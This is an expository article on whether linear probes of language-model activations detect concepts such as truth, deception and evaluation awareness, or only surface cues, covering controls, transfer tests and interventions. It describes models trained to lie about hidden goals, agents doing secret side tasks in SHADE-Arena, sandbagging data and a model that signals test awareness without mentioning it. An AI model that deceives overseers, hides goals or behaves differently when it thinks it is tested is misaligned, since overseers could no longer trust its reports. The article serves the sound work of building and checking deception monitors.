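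These results suggest that different models encode some concepts in ways that a linear map can match. But the transferred AUROC isn't a fair measure of how strongly each model represents a concept. The map also has to be fitted, and it may fit some pairs of models better than others. The probe also keeps any confound from its original training data. If the AUROC is lower in the second model, the map may fit poorly, or the second model may represent the concept less clearly.

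## Which controls can rule out a surface detector?

Six kinds of control can help show whether a probe relies on a surface cue. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Control | Explanation it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Memorisation, or a lucky pick among many layers | Any real regularity in the data, including a surface cue |
| Text-only baseline | The probe uses only what that baseline can extract | Subtler cues in the text |
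| Minimal pairs | Anything the two texts share, such as topic and length | The edited words and whatever changes with them |
| Crossing the label with a cue | The cue alone produces the score | A slight reliance on the cue, and all other cues |
| Reversing the cue | A slight reliance on that cue | All other cues |
| Independently built data | Quirks of one dataset, including unnoticed ones | Cues that both datasets share |

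### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe could do this by identifying the word and outputting its usual tag. To measure how much a probe can memorise, they built a control task that assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and uses that tag wherever the word occurs. "Run" might be a preposition everywhere, for example, so grammar doesn't help predict the tags. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

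| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was barely better than the linear probe at the real task but much better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but their selectivity was 5.4 points higher, so the first layer's small advantage may come from making individual words easier to identify.

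Later work questioned the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control tag ignores context, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context. It therefore considers a model that only memorises to be the best one for the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets the tag from the language model through a prompt instead of a separate classifier. This method still reached 74.48% on random tags, which casts doubt on the assumption that only a probe can learn them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure also reflects the effort needed to learn the labels.

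High selectivity can't be taken as a sign that the activations encode the target property if the data contain a surface cue, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still treats it as one. In the earlier example, where only test prompts have lettered options, a format detector gets 100% on the real labels. If a coin flip decides each prompt's label instead, format predicts nothing and the detector's held-out accuracy falls to 50%. Its selectivity is therefore 50 points, the same as that of a probe that perfectly detects testing.

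Shuffled labels may not even reveal memorisation here. Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words occur in the training and test data. Most prompts in a probing dataset occur only once, so memorising their random labels doesn't help a probe on held-out prompts. Random labels can still show the chance level of a whole procedure, including the choice of the best layer, much as Noël's content-free directions did.

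Researchers can also shuffle labels only among examples that share a suspected cue, so that the cue still predicts the labels. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning leads to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position, which leaves position as the only predictor of the labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone can't explain those probes' scores, although another cue might.

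### When is a text classifier a fair rival?

Noël's word-count classifier separated the 400 test-awareness prompts far better than the published probes did, but it was trained on labelled examples of those prompts and could fit any quirk in them. The probes were trained on contrast prompts and could use only what carried over to the target data. A transferred probe's lower AUROC therefore doesn't show that the activations contain less information than the words.

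A fair comparison trains the probe and a text-only classifier on the same labels. To test whether the probe transfers better, researchers can train both on the contrast prompts and test both on the target data. To test whether activations add anything on the target data, they can train both there and test them on held-out examples. For the first comparison, sentence vectors make a stronger text baseline than word counts, which can't use words that didn't appear in the contrast prompts.

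Comparing scores within one class also helps. If the ordinary prompts that the probe scores highest are the same ones that the text classifier mislabels as tests, both probably respond to the same wording.

### From minimal pairs to reversed cues

A minimal pair consists of two texts that differ only in the detail that determines the label, such as "The first moon landing was in 1969" and the same sentence with 1959. Topic, length and layout therefore can't explain a difference in score. But the edit also changes how common the wording is, because texts about the moon mention 1969 far more often than 1959. Goldowsky-Dill's training examples were also close to minimal pairs. They differed only in the instruction, and that difference misled the probe.

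Crossing stops a known cue from predicting the label by pairing each of the cue's values equally often with each label. Hollinsworth and colleagues used this design for much of their training dataset, FIBS. About three quarters of FIBS consists of existing conversations to which they added a question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply.

| Original answer | Inserted reply | Label of the reply |
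|---|---|---|
| true | Yes | honest |
| true | No | lie |
| false | Yes | lie |
| false | No | honest |

Neither the word "Yes" nor an earlier false answer predicts the label. As in the game of allies and rivals, a linear probe can't predict it by adding a feature for the answer to a feature for the reply. It needs a feature that already combines them. In the largest Qwen3.5 model, linear probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.925 across six layers on held-out FIBS data, so the activations apparently contain such a feature. That feature could still be the probability the model assigns to the reply, one of the confounds that von Klinski's group tested.

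A crossed test can miss a slight reliance on the cue. In the earlier two-feature example, the classes differed by 1 in the concept and by 4 in the format. A probe with weights (1, 0.2) puts most of its weight on the concept, but the difference in format still shifts its score by 0.8, compared with 1 for the concept.

| Test data | AUROC of w = (1, 0) | AUROC of w = (1, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 0.76 | 0.89 |
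| Same format in both classes | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Format reversed | 0.76 | 0.56 |

The two probes look equally good when both classes have the same format, so only reversing the format reveals the difference. Von Klinski's tests of likelihood, persona belief and compliance were reversals of this kind, which is why they could push AUROCs far below chance. But a reversal tests only the cue the researchers thought of, and it often requires odd texts that a monitor would rarely encounter.

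### Transfer to independently built data

Testing on data from another source can break accidental links between surface cues and labels, even links nobody has noticed. An informal test, posted online in August 2026 without peer review, used three deception datasets from Goldowsky-Dill's group, covering role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. The author trained logistic regressions on five models with one to nine billion parameters. On held-out examples from the same dataset, each model's mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across 30 tests on a different dataset, the mean was 0.468.

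In all five models, probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging ranked responses in reverse, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. The other 25 tests in that average had a mean of 0.52. The role-play data contain free-form dialogues and the sandbagging data contain multiple-choice answers, so format may be responsible, but the test did not isolate it. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote all the responses and the small models only processed its text, so the result may not apply to a model's own lies.

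If a probe fails to transfer between two deception datasets, it may have learned a surface cue, or the datasets may contain different kinds of deception that the model represents differently. Successful transfer is better evidence, provided that the datasets don't share a cue. They often do, because both use prompts that tell the model to deceive.

### Lies without an instruction

Cooney and colleagues removed that shared cue by training models to lie. For example, they used a system prompt to instruct a Qwen model to assume that the user is a woman and deny knowing the user's gender. They collected its responses, had GPT-5.5 make small edits, and fine-tuned the model on the result without the system prompt. They made 13 models this way, with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. They kept only lies where the model's written reasoning contradicted its answer, and compared them with honest answers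 to control questions, such as whether the model knew the user's age.

Models with a hidden belief about the user's gender also acted on it outside these conversations. For example, when a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about their own day, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender, one model used feminine forms. On unfamiliar tasks like this, models built on the older Qwen version acted on the belief in 60% of cases, and those built on the newer version did so in 78%.

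The table gives medians for lies that a prompt requested and for trained lies.

| Detector | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's design | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Probabilities of yes and no on 50 unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

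The researchers retrained each detector for every model, so the drop does not come from applying a frozen probe to changed weights. To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the kind of lie, they also gave the original models the gender instructions as a system prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe then had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. Goldowsky-Dill's design did poorly even on the prompted original models, so that probe seems unsuited to this kind of lie.

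The labels are still uncertain. The researchers had trained the models on reasoning that stated the belief, so the reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. The topic also varies with the label. A model with a secret about gender lies only about gender and answers honestly about other things. A probe trained elsewhere would not be expected to have learned this difference, but the topic could still happen to raise or lower its score.

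### Awareness of a test that the model does not mention

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) looked for a behavioural label for evaluation awareness. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on documents about fictional models that add a section sign (§) to their answers when they believe they are being tested. Further training taught the model to keep using the sign but stop writing about the test in its reasoning. On HarmBench, the sign appeared in 5.0% of responses. The rate rose to 94.3% when the system prompt announced an evaluation and fell to zero when it ruled one out.

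Within one dataset, some prompts produce the sign and others don't. A probe that only distinguishes benchmarks from chat logs can't predict which ones do, because all the prompts come from the same source. Donnelly and colleagues fitted ten linear probes on the original model, without using the sign as a label, and applied them to the fine-tuned model just before it began to reason. The best probe came from reasoning in which the original model mentioned a test. The last column shows a direction from contrast prompts.

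| Dataset | AUROC, best probe | AUROC, contrast prompts |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, conversations with real users | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench, harmful requests with optional test cues | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers, agent tasks with hints of a test | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

The BBH scores are poor evidence of awareness. BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the best probe's median falls from 0.661 to 0.527. The 0.661 is itself somewhat inflated, because it is the highest median among ten probes at the most favourable reading position.

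These low scores don't prove that probes miss awareness, because the sign is an imperfect label. It appeared in 99.7% of responses to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and was most common on prompts where the original model had remarked on an exam-like question. It was slightly less common where the model had remarked on the user's intention to test it. The sign may therefore mostly track exam-like questions. The model might also recognise a test only while reasoning, after the position where the probes read. Finally, the probes weren't trained on the sign, and a probe that was might do better.

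### Subtracting the score for "No"

Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results by cancelling much of the influence of the prefix. They add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to a conversation and run the model twice, once with the inserted reply "Yes." and once with "No." They then subtract one probe score from the other. For a linear probe, we can split the two activations into parts,

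h_yes = p + a_yes + r_yes

h_no = p + a_no + r_no

where p is what the conversation contributes to both, a is the effect of the reply that is the same in every conversation, and r depends on how the reply fits this conversation. The difference between the scores is

s_yes − s_no = w·(a_yes − a_no) + w·(r_yes − r_no)

The shared part p and the probe's offset cancel. The first term on the right is the same for every conversation, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Here is an invented example in which a high score indicates a lie.

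| Conversation | Score with "Yes" | Score with "No" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer about gardening | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Lie about gardening | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Honest answer about a crime | 3.2 | 4.0 | −0.8 |

Using only the score with "Yes" would rank the honest answer about a crime as the most deceptive. The difference ranks the lie first.

Anything in the prefix that affects the two replies differently does not cancel. An instruction to answer every question with "Yes", for example, changes how well each reply fits. Even an effect common to both replies cancels only approximately for the linear probes in this study, because the researchers convert scores to probabilities before subtracting. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 give probabilities that differ by 0.24, but if the prefix adds 4 to both scores, the difference shrinks to 0.02.

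### Transfer from FIBS

The researchers trained their probes on FIBS and tested them on SHADE-Arena, where AI agents do simulated jobs and the system prompt sometimes orders a secret side task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, and the best language model monitoring the agents' actions reached 0.977. The system prompt again varies with the label, and the activations the probes read could reflect it, while the monitoring models had no access to it.

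However, a probe that detects only the order to do a side task can't explain the result. The negative examples include steps that agents took after receiving the order but before starting on it, and such a probe would score these the same as the positive steps. Given the numbers of steps for the three largest models, its AUROC would be only 0.81 to 0.85. The probes must therefore detect something more, although part of it could be how far the job has progressed, since the positive steps always come after the harmless ones.

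For the harder test, Hollinsworth and colleagues used Cooney's models, which had been trained to lie, and one new model. They removed the written reasoning and compared each model's denials of its own hidden goal with its honest denials of other models' goals. They fitted new probes for each model, but only on FIBS. The linear column below averages probes from six layers, while the axial probe is a small transformer that reads several layers and tokens. The last column uses only the relative probability that the model gives to "No" and "Yes" after the added question, without any activations.

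| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, linear | AUROC, axial | AUROC, model's own reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers users towards animal welfare | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Fails at maths in English | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
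| Assumes the user is a man | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Promotes Bird Labs, a fictional company | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The Bird Labs model is the best control for surface cues. It has the goal of promoting the company only if the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer, so denying this goal is a lie to enterprise customers but true for free customers. A detector of the denial's wording would flag both. With a threshold that flagged at most 2% of honest answers to enterprise customers, the axial probe caught 94% of the lies to them and flagged 2% of the corresponding denials to free customers.

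The probe also picks up some other difference, because the AUROC for free customers was still 0.745. A perfect lie detector would score 0.5 there, since all the denials are true. The probe may respond partly to the topic, or to traces of the goal that training left behind.

The last column of the table has a median of 0.91, the same as the axial probe, so for these lies a probe may add little to what the model's own choice between "Yes" and "No" already shows. That choice depends on what the model has learned, so it is not a surface cue in the text. But the probe could be detecting which reply the model prefers instead of a separate representation of lying.

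Hollinsworth and colleagues also report a median AUROC of 0.94 for their axial probe on Cooney's models, compared with 0.75 for Cooney's "Did you lie?" probe. The axial probe could read activations influenced by the written reasoning, which states the hidden goal, so this comparison is weaker evidence against a surface detector than the results in the table. A better architecture accounts for 0.09 to 0.21 of the gap, depending on which layer's linear probe is the reference. The researchers did not separate the effects of training data, test questions and reading position.

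They suspect that the model with the maths secret does not fully believe in its goal when a conversation contains no maths. When they added an earlier turn in which it answered a maths question, the axial probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The added turn may have activated the belief, as they argue, but it also contains a deliberately wrong answer, so the text itself now provides evidence of the lie.

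## Do interventions show that the model uses what the probe reads?

Controls on data and labels can narrow down which property a probe's score follows, but they can't show whether the model uses that property. To test this, researchers change an activation while the model is running and compare the output with the original. If the later layers use what the probe reads, an edit that changes the probe's score should also change the output in a predictable way.

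### Adding, removing and swapping

Let u = w/|w| be the probe's weight vector w scaled to length 1. Then u·h is the component of the activation h along the probe's direction. Three interventions change only this component.

Adding: h′ = h + αu

Removing: h′ = h − (u·h)u

Swapping: h′ = h + (u·h_s − u·h)u

Here α sets the size of the push, and h_s is the activation from another input. The table shows the interventions on a true statement with h = (2, 1), using a truth probe with u = (0.6, 0.8), so the component of h along u starts at 2.

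| Intervention | New activation | New component | Prediction if the model uses truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add with α = 3 | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | The model calls more statements true, and more of them as α grows |
| Remove | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | The model no longer distinguishes true statements from false ones |
| Swap in −1 from a false statement | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 | The model calls this statement false but otherwise behaves normally |

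Removing a component can change the activation as much as a large push does. If the component normally lies between 18 and 22, setting it to 0 creates an activation unlike any the later layers have received. Setting it to the average, 20, is safer. Swapping in the component's value from another input also keeps it within the normal range.

Researchers can also swap the whole activation. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true. They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from a run about Toronto. The answer shifted most when they replaced activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement or just before the answer. This shows where the relevant information is but not which direction matters, because a whole activation contains much besides truth.

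### Information that the model does not need

Two studies from 2020 showed that a probe can decode a property that isn't useful to the model. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the training data used only past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from one network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training data had mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%. The probe was a small neural network, not a linear probe.

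Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word embeddings. In a separate comparison, starting from random embeddings instead reduced the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. A network can therefore retain a property of its input without needing it. But the researchers changed the training task rather than the activations, so they did not rule out that the network's answers depended on tense.

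In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed linearly readable information about a grammatical property from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They fitted a linear classifier for the property, projected out its directions, and repeated this on what remained until a new classifier barely beat guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

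| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words predicted without the property | Words predicted without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
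| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

With nothing removed, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. Removing part-of-speech information lowered this accuracy far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that BERT uses that information. Removing phrase-boundary information did not lower accuracy, although a probe could decode the boundaries well above the 59% that guessing would achieve.

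Elazar's group also concludes that grammatical relations are important for word prediction, but the control supports this only weakly. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing any 738 directions leaves only 30 for predicting words.

The result for phrase boundaries also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in the experiment above. When that word was hidden, accuracy was 57.7% before any removal. It fell to 56.9% after information about phrase starts was removed, and to 56.2% after information about phrase ends was removed. These drops are small but slightly larger than those from removing random directions.

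If researchers project out one linear probe's direction and nothing changes, the model may be using the same information along another direction. Phrase boundaries, for example, have only two classes, yet researchers had to project out 22 and 36 directions to make them undecodable.

### Two probes with similar accuracy and different effects

Marks and Tegmark tested whether the direction of a truth probe influences a model's judgement. They showed Llama-2 models a Spanish word with a right or wrong English translation and had the model label the statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". During the run, they added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it for true ones. With D as the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", they defined the effect on false statements as

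effect = (D_changed − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

An effect of 0 means that the push did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. For example, if D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, a push that raises D for false statements to 0.3 has an effect of 0.75. The effect on true statements is calculated the same way, with true and false swapped.

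| Training data for the probe | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Locations of cities | difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Comparisons of numbers | logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Comparisons of numbers | difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
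| Likely and unlikely text | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The probes trained on number comparisons classified the translations with over 95% accuracy in both models, with every training method. Yet in the smaller model, the logistic direction had almost no effect on the answers. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the difference of means finds directions with more causal influence.

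The size of the push may explain part of this advantage. Each push was scaled to move the probe's score from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. For a difference-of-means probe, the push is the difference Δ between the class means. For a direction at an angle φ to Δ, the push has length |Δ| cos φ, so at a cosine of 0.3 it is only 30% as long. Pushing along Δ also shifts every other feature that differs on average between true and false statements. Pushes of equal length would give a fairer comparison of the directions.

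The last two rows of the table are the most puzzling. Those probes were trained on texts that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, not on factual statements. They did worse than chance on some truth datasets, yet the difference-of-means direction changed the smaller model's answers about as much as some truth directions did. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because likelihood and truth have a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish translations. On negated translations the correlation is −0.89, because a model finds "Paris is not in France" more probable than the same sentence with another country. Repeating the intervention on the negated translations would help separate likelihood from truth, because a truth direction should still push the answer towards "TRUE".

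### How an intervention can mislead

The earlier difference-of-means probe has a weight of 1 for the concept c and 4 for the format f. If the model's later layers use only c, this probe can pass or fail depending on the test.

Adding αu raises c by α/√17, or about 0.24α. Setting α = 10 raises c by about 2.4, more than twice the normal gap of 1 between the classes. The model's behaviour then changes as if the concept were present, even though the probe mostly reads format.

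Random directions of the same length are a common but weak control for this. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with the direction the model uses, compared with 0.24 for the probe in this example. A direction for a known confound is a better comparison.

Removing the probe's direction changes c to (16c − 4f)/17. The result depends on the test data.

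| Test data | Gap in c before removal | Gap in c after removal | AUROC of c after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Same format in both classes | 1 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

Before removal, the AUROC of c is 0.76 in both cases. After removal, the model can no longer separate the classes on data like the training set, so a researcher would conclude that it relies on what the probe reads. On the balanced data, the model separates them almost as well as before. This happens because removing a difference of means makes the two class averages equal in every coordinate, no matter how much of the difference comes from a confound. A removal test therefore needs data in which the suspected cue does not vary with the label.

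Removing the probe's direction may also leave the model's output unchanged even when the model uses the concept. For example, if two tokens carry the information, a later layer can still read it from one after it is projected out of the other. Removing the direction at every token and layer makes this less likely, but it is also more likely to disrupt other computations.

Even if all three interventions work, the direction may still represent a surface cue, because models use surface cues too. Suppose a model becomes more cautious whenever a prompt has lettered answer options. Removing a format direction would then make it less cautious, and swapping in the component from a multiple-choice question would make it more cautious. To find out whether the direction represents testing rather than format, researchers could remove it on free-form tests that the model recognises as tests. This should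 affect the model's caution only if the direction represents testing.

Interventions on the two candidate properties should have different effects in Jayabahu's game, where the model tells allies the secret bit and gives rivals the opposite. Pushing towards "the bit is 1" along a truth direction should make the model answer 1 to allies and 0 to rivals, whereas pushing towards 1 along a direction for the prescribed answer should make it answer 1 to both.

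### Two informal audits

Two audits posted online in 2026, neither peer reviewed, illustrate these problems. One tested whether directions that detect refusal or sycophancy also control them. According to its author, every direction could steer the behaviour and detected it with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but the results include an AUROC of 0.49 for the difference-of-means direction in Mistral. Removing the directions gave mixed results.

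| Model and behaviour | Removing the difference of means | Removing the logistic direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | behaviour fell | behaviour fell |
| Gemma-2, refusal | behaviour rose by 3 points | behaviour fell |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | behaviour fell | no effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | no reduction | no reduction at three of four checkpoints |

Neither method was consistently better, whereas Marks and Tegmark found the difference of means better. The author argues that in Gemma and Mistral the difference of means mostly captured a confound, such as formality, so removing that direction left the concept intact. In Gemma, excluding the direction of greatest variation within the classes turned the 3-point rise into a 17-point fall.

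That explanation is plausible but incomplete. As in the table above, removing the direction equalises the class averages on the data used to compute it, so the concept can't remain in that data as a difference in averages. It could remain at other tokens, or on prompts where the confound is weaker.

The author also argues that a safety monitor must pass the removal test. This seems too strict if the monitor only has to detect a behaviour, since reading a reliable by-product of that behaviour would be enough. It makes more sense if developers also want to suppress the behaviour through the probe's direction.

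The other audit examined a probe meant to detect whether a model believes someone is monitoring it. The probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.50 when the author deleted a single tag from the prompt. Deleting a random stretch of the same length made little difference. The author concluded that the probe tracked the prompt text rather than the model's internal state.

But that tag, which distinguished free users from paying ones, was the model's only way to infer that it was being monitored. Without it, even a perfect probe for the model's belief should fall to chance. Deleting the tag therefore shows that the probe's score depends on it, but doesn't rule out that the model formed a belief from it. A better test would give the model the same information in different words. The behaviour also persisted after the probe's direction was removed. This is evidence that the model doesn't use that direction,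 but the behaviour could also have persisted because the model stores the same information elsewhere.

A known refusal direction served as a positive control. Removing it cut refusals from 79% to 47%, while removing a random direction changed the rate by only 2 points. Steering gave a less clear result, because subtracting the refusal direction changed the rate by 18 points but a perpendicular direction changed it by 17.

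### What counts as a representation?

Philosophers have tried to specify what a probe and an intervention must show before we can say that a model represents something. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks for different theories, not as a strict definition.

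A probe that succeeds on held-out data is enough to meet the information criterion. To show use, researchers have to remove the information while leaving what other probes read almost unchanged, and the model's output must then get worse "in an expected way". In Harding's example, a model has to continue "the man with the children". If the intervention removes the information about whether the subject is singular, the model should become unsure between "is" and "are". A switch from "is" to "was" would not count, even if it made the prediction worse.

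Researchers test for misrepresentation by correcting an activation and checking whether a mistake disappears. Suppose BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If changing the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun makes BERT more likely to accept the sentence, that supports this explanation.

We can't tell an error from a correct representation of something else just by measuring how much information an internal state carries. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person wearing prism glasses who reaches left for an object on the right. Their internal state carries as much information about what they see as anyone else's, so the amount of information can't explain the mistake. Similarly, when a truth probe gives a low score to a true but surprising statement, the activation is wrong if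 it represents truth but correct if it represents likelihood.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes the third criterion. It argues that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain a system's successes and failures, so a test for representation need not include misrepresentation. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) keeps the criterion and applies it to interventions. If a variable stands for whether two faces have the same expression, setting it to "different" for two smiling faces makes both the variable and the output incorrect.

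In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for a representation to count as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means the representation is mostly right where the model should know the answer. Coherence means the truth values it assigns are logically consistent and stay the same when statements are rephrased. Uniformity means the same decoding method works across subjects. Use means the representation guides the output as a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's third criterion redundant for beliefs, because anything that represents truth can assign a statement the wrong truth value.

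The difference-of-means probe trained on number comparisons in Llama-2-70B meets these requirements only in part.

| Requirement | Evidence for this probe | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information and accuracy | Over 95% accuracy on Spanish translations | Cases where truth differs from common belief |
| Coherence | Trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" | Whether a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts |
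| Uniformity | Transfers from numbers to Spanish words | A wider range of subjects |
| Use | Pushes had effects of 0.66 and 1.03 | Effects on tasks other than judging statements, and a control for likelihood |
| Misrepresentation | A push made the model call true statements false | Whether correcting the component repairs the model's own mistakes |

A highly accurate probe can still be incoherent. If it is wrong about 10% of statements and 10% of their negations, it could give the same verdict to a statement and its negation in up to 20% of pairs. Herrmann and Levinstein also see some evidence against uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's results, because the direction that separates true from false can differ even between statements about cities and their negations.

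The evidence that the model uses what the probe reads is narrow because researchers had asked the model directly whether each statement was true. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a broader test. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should start recommending something else, such as a newspaper.

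A language model could plausibly use truth even when the prompt doesn't ask about it, because the truth of earlier statements can help it predict later text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of the text that followed. If a large model uses truth in this way, pushing a true statement's activations towards false should raise the probability the model assigns to falsehoods in the rest of the text.
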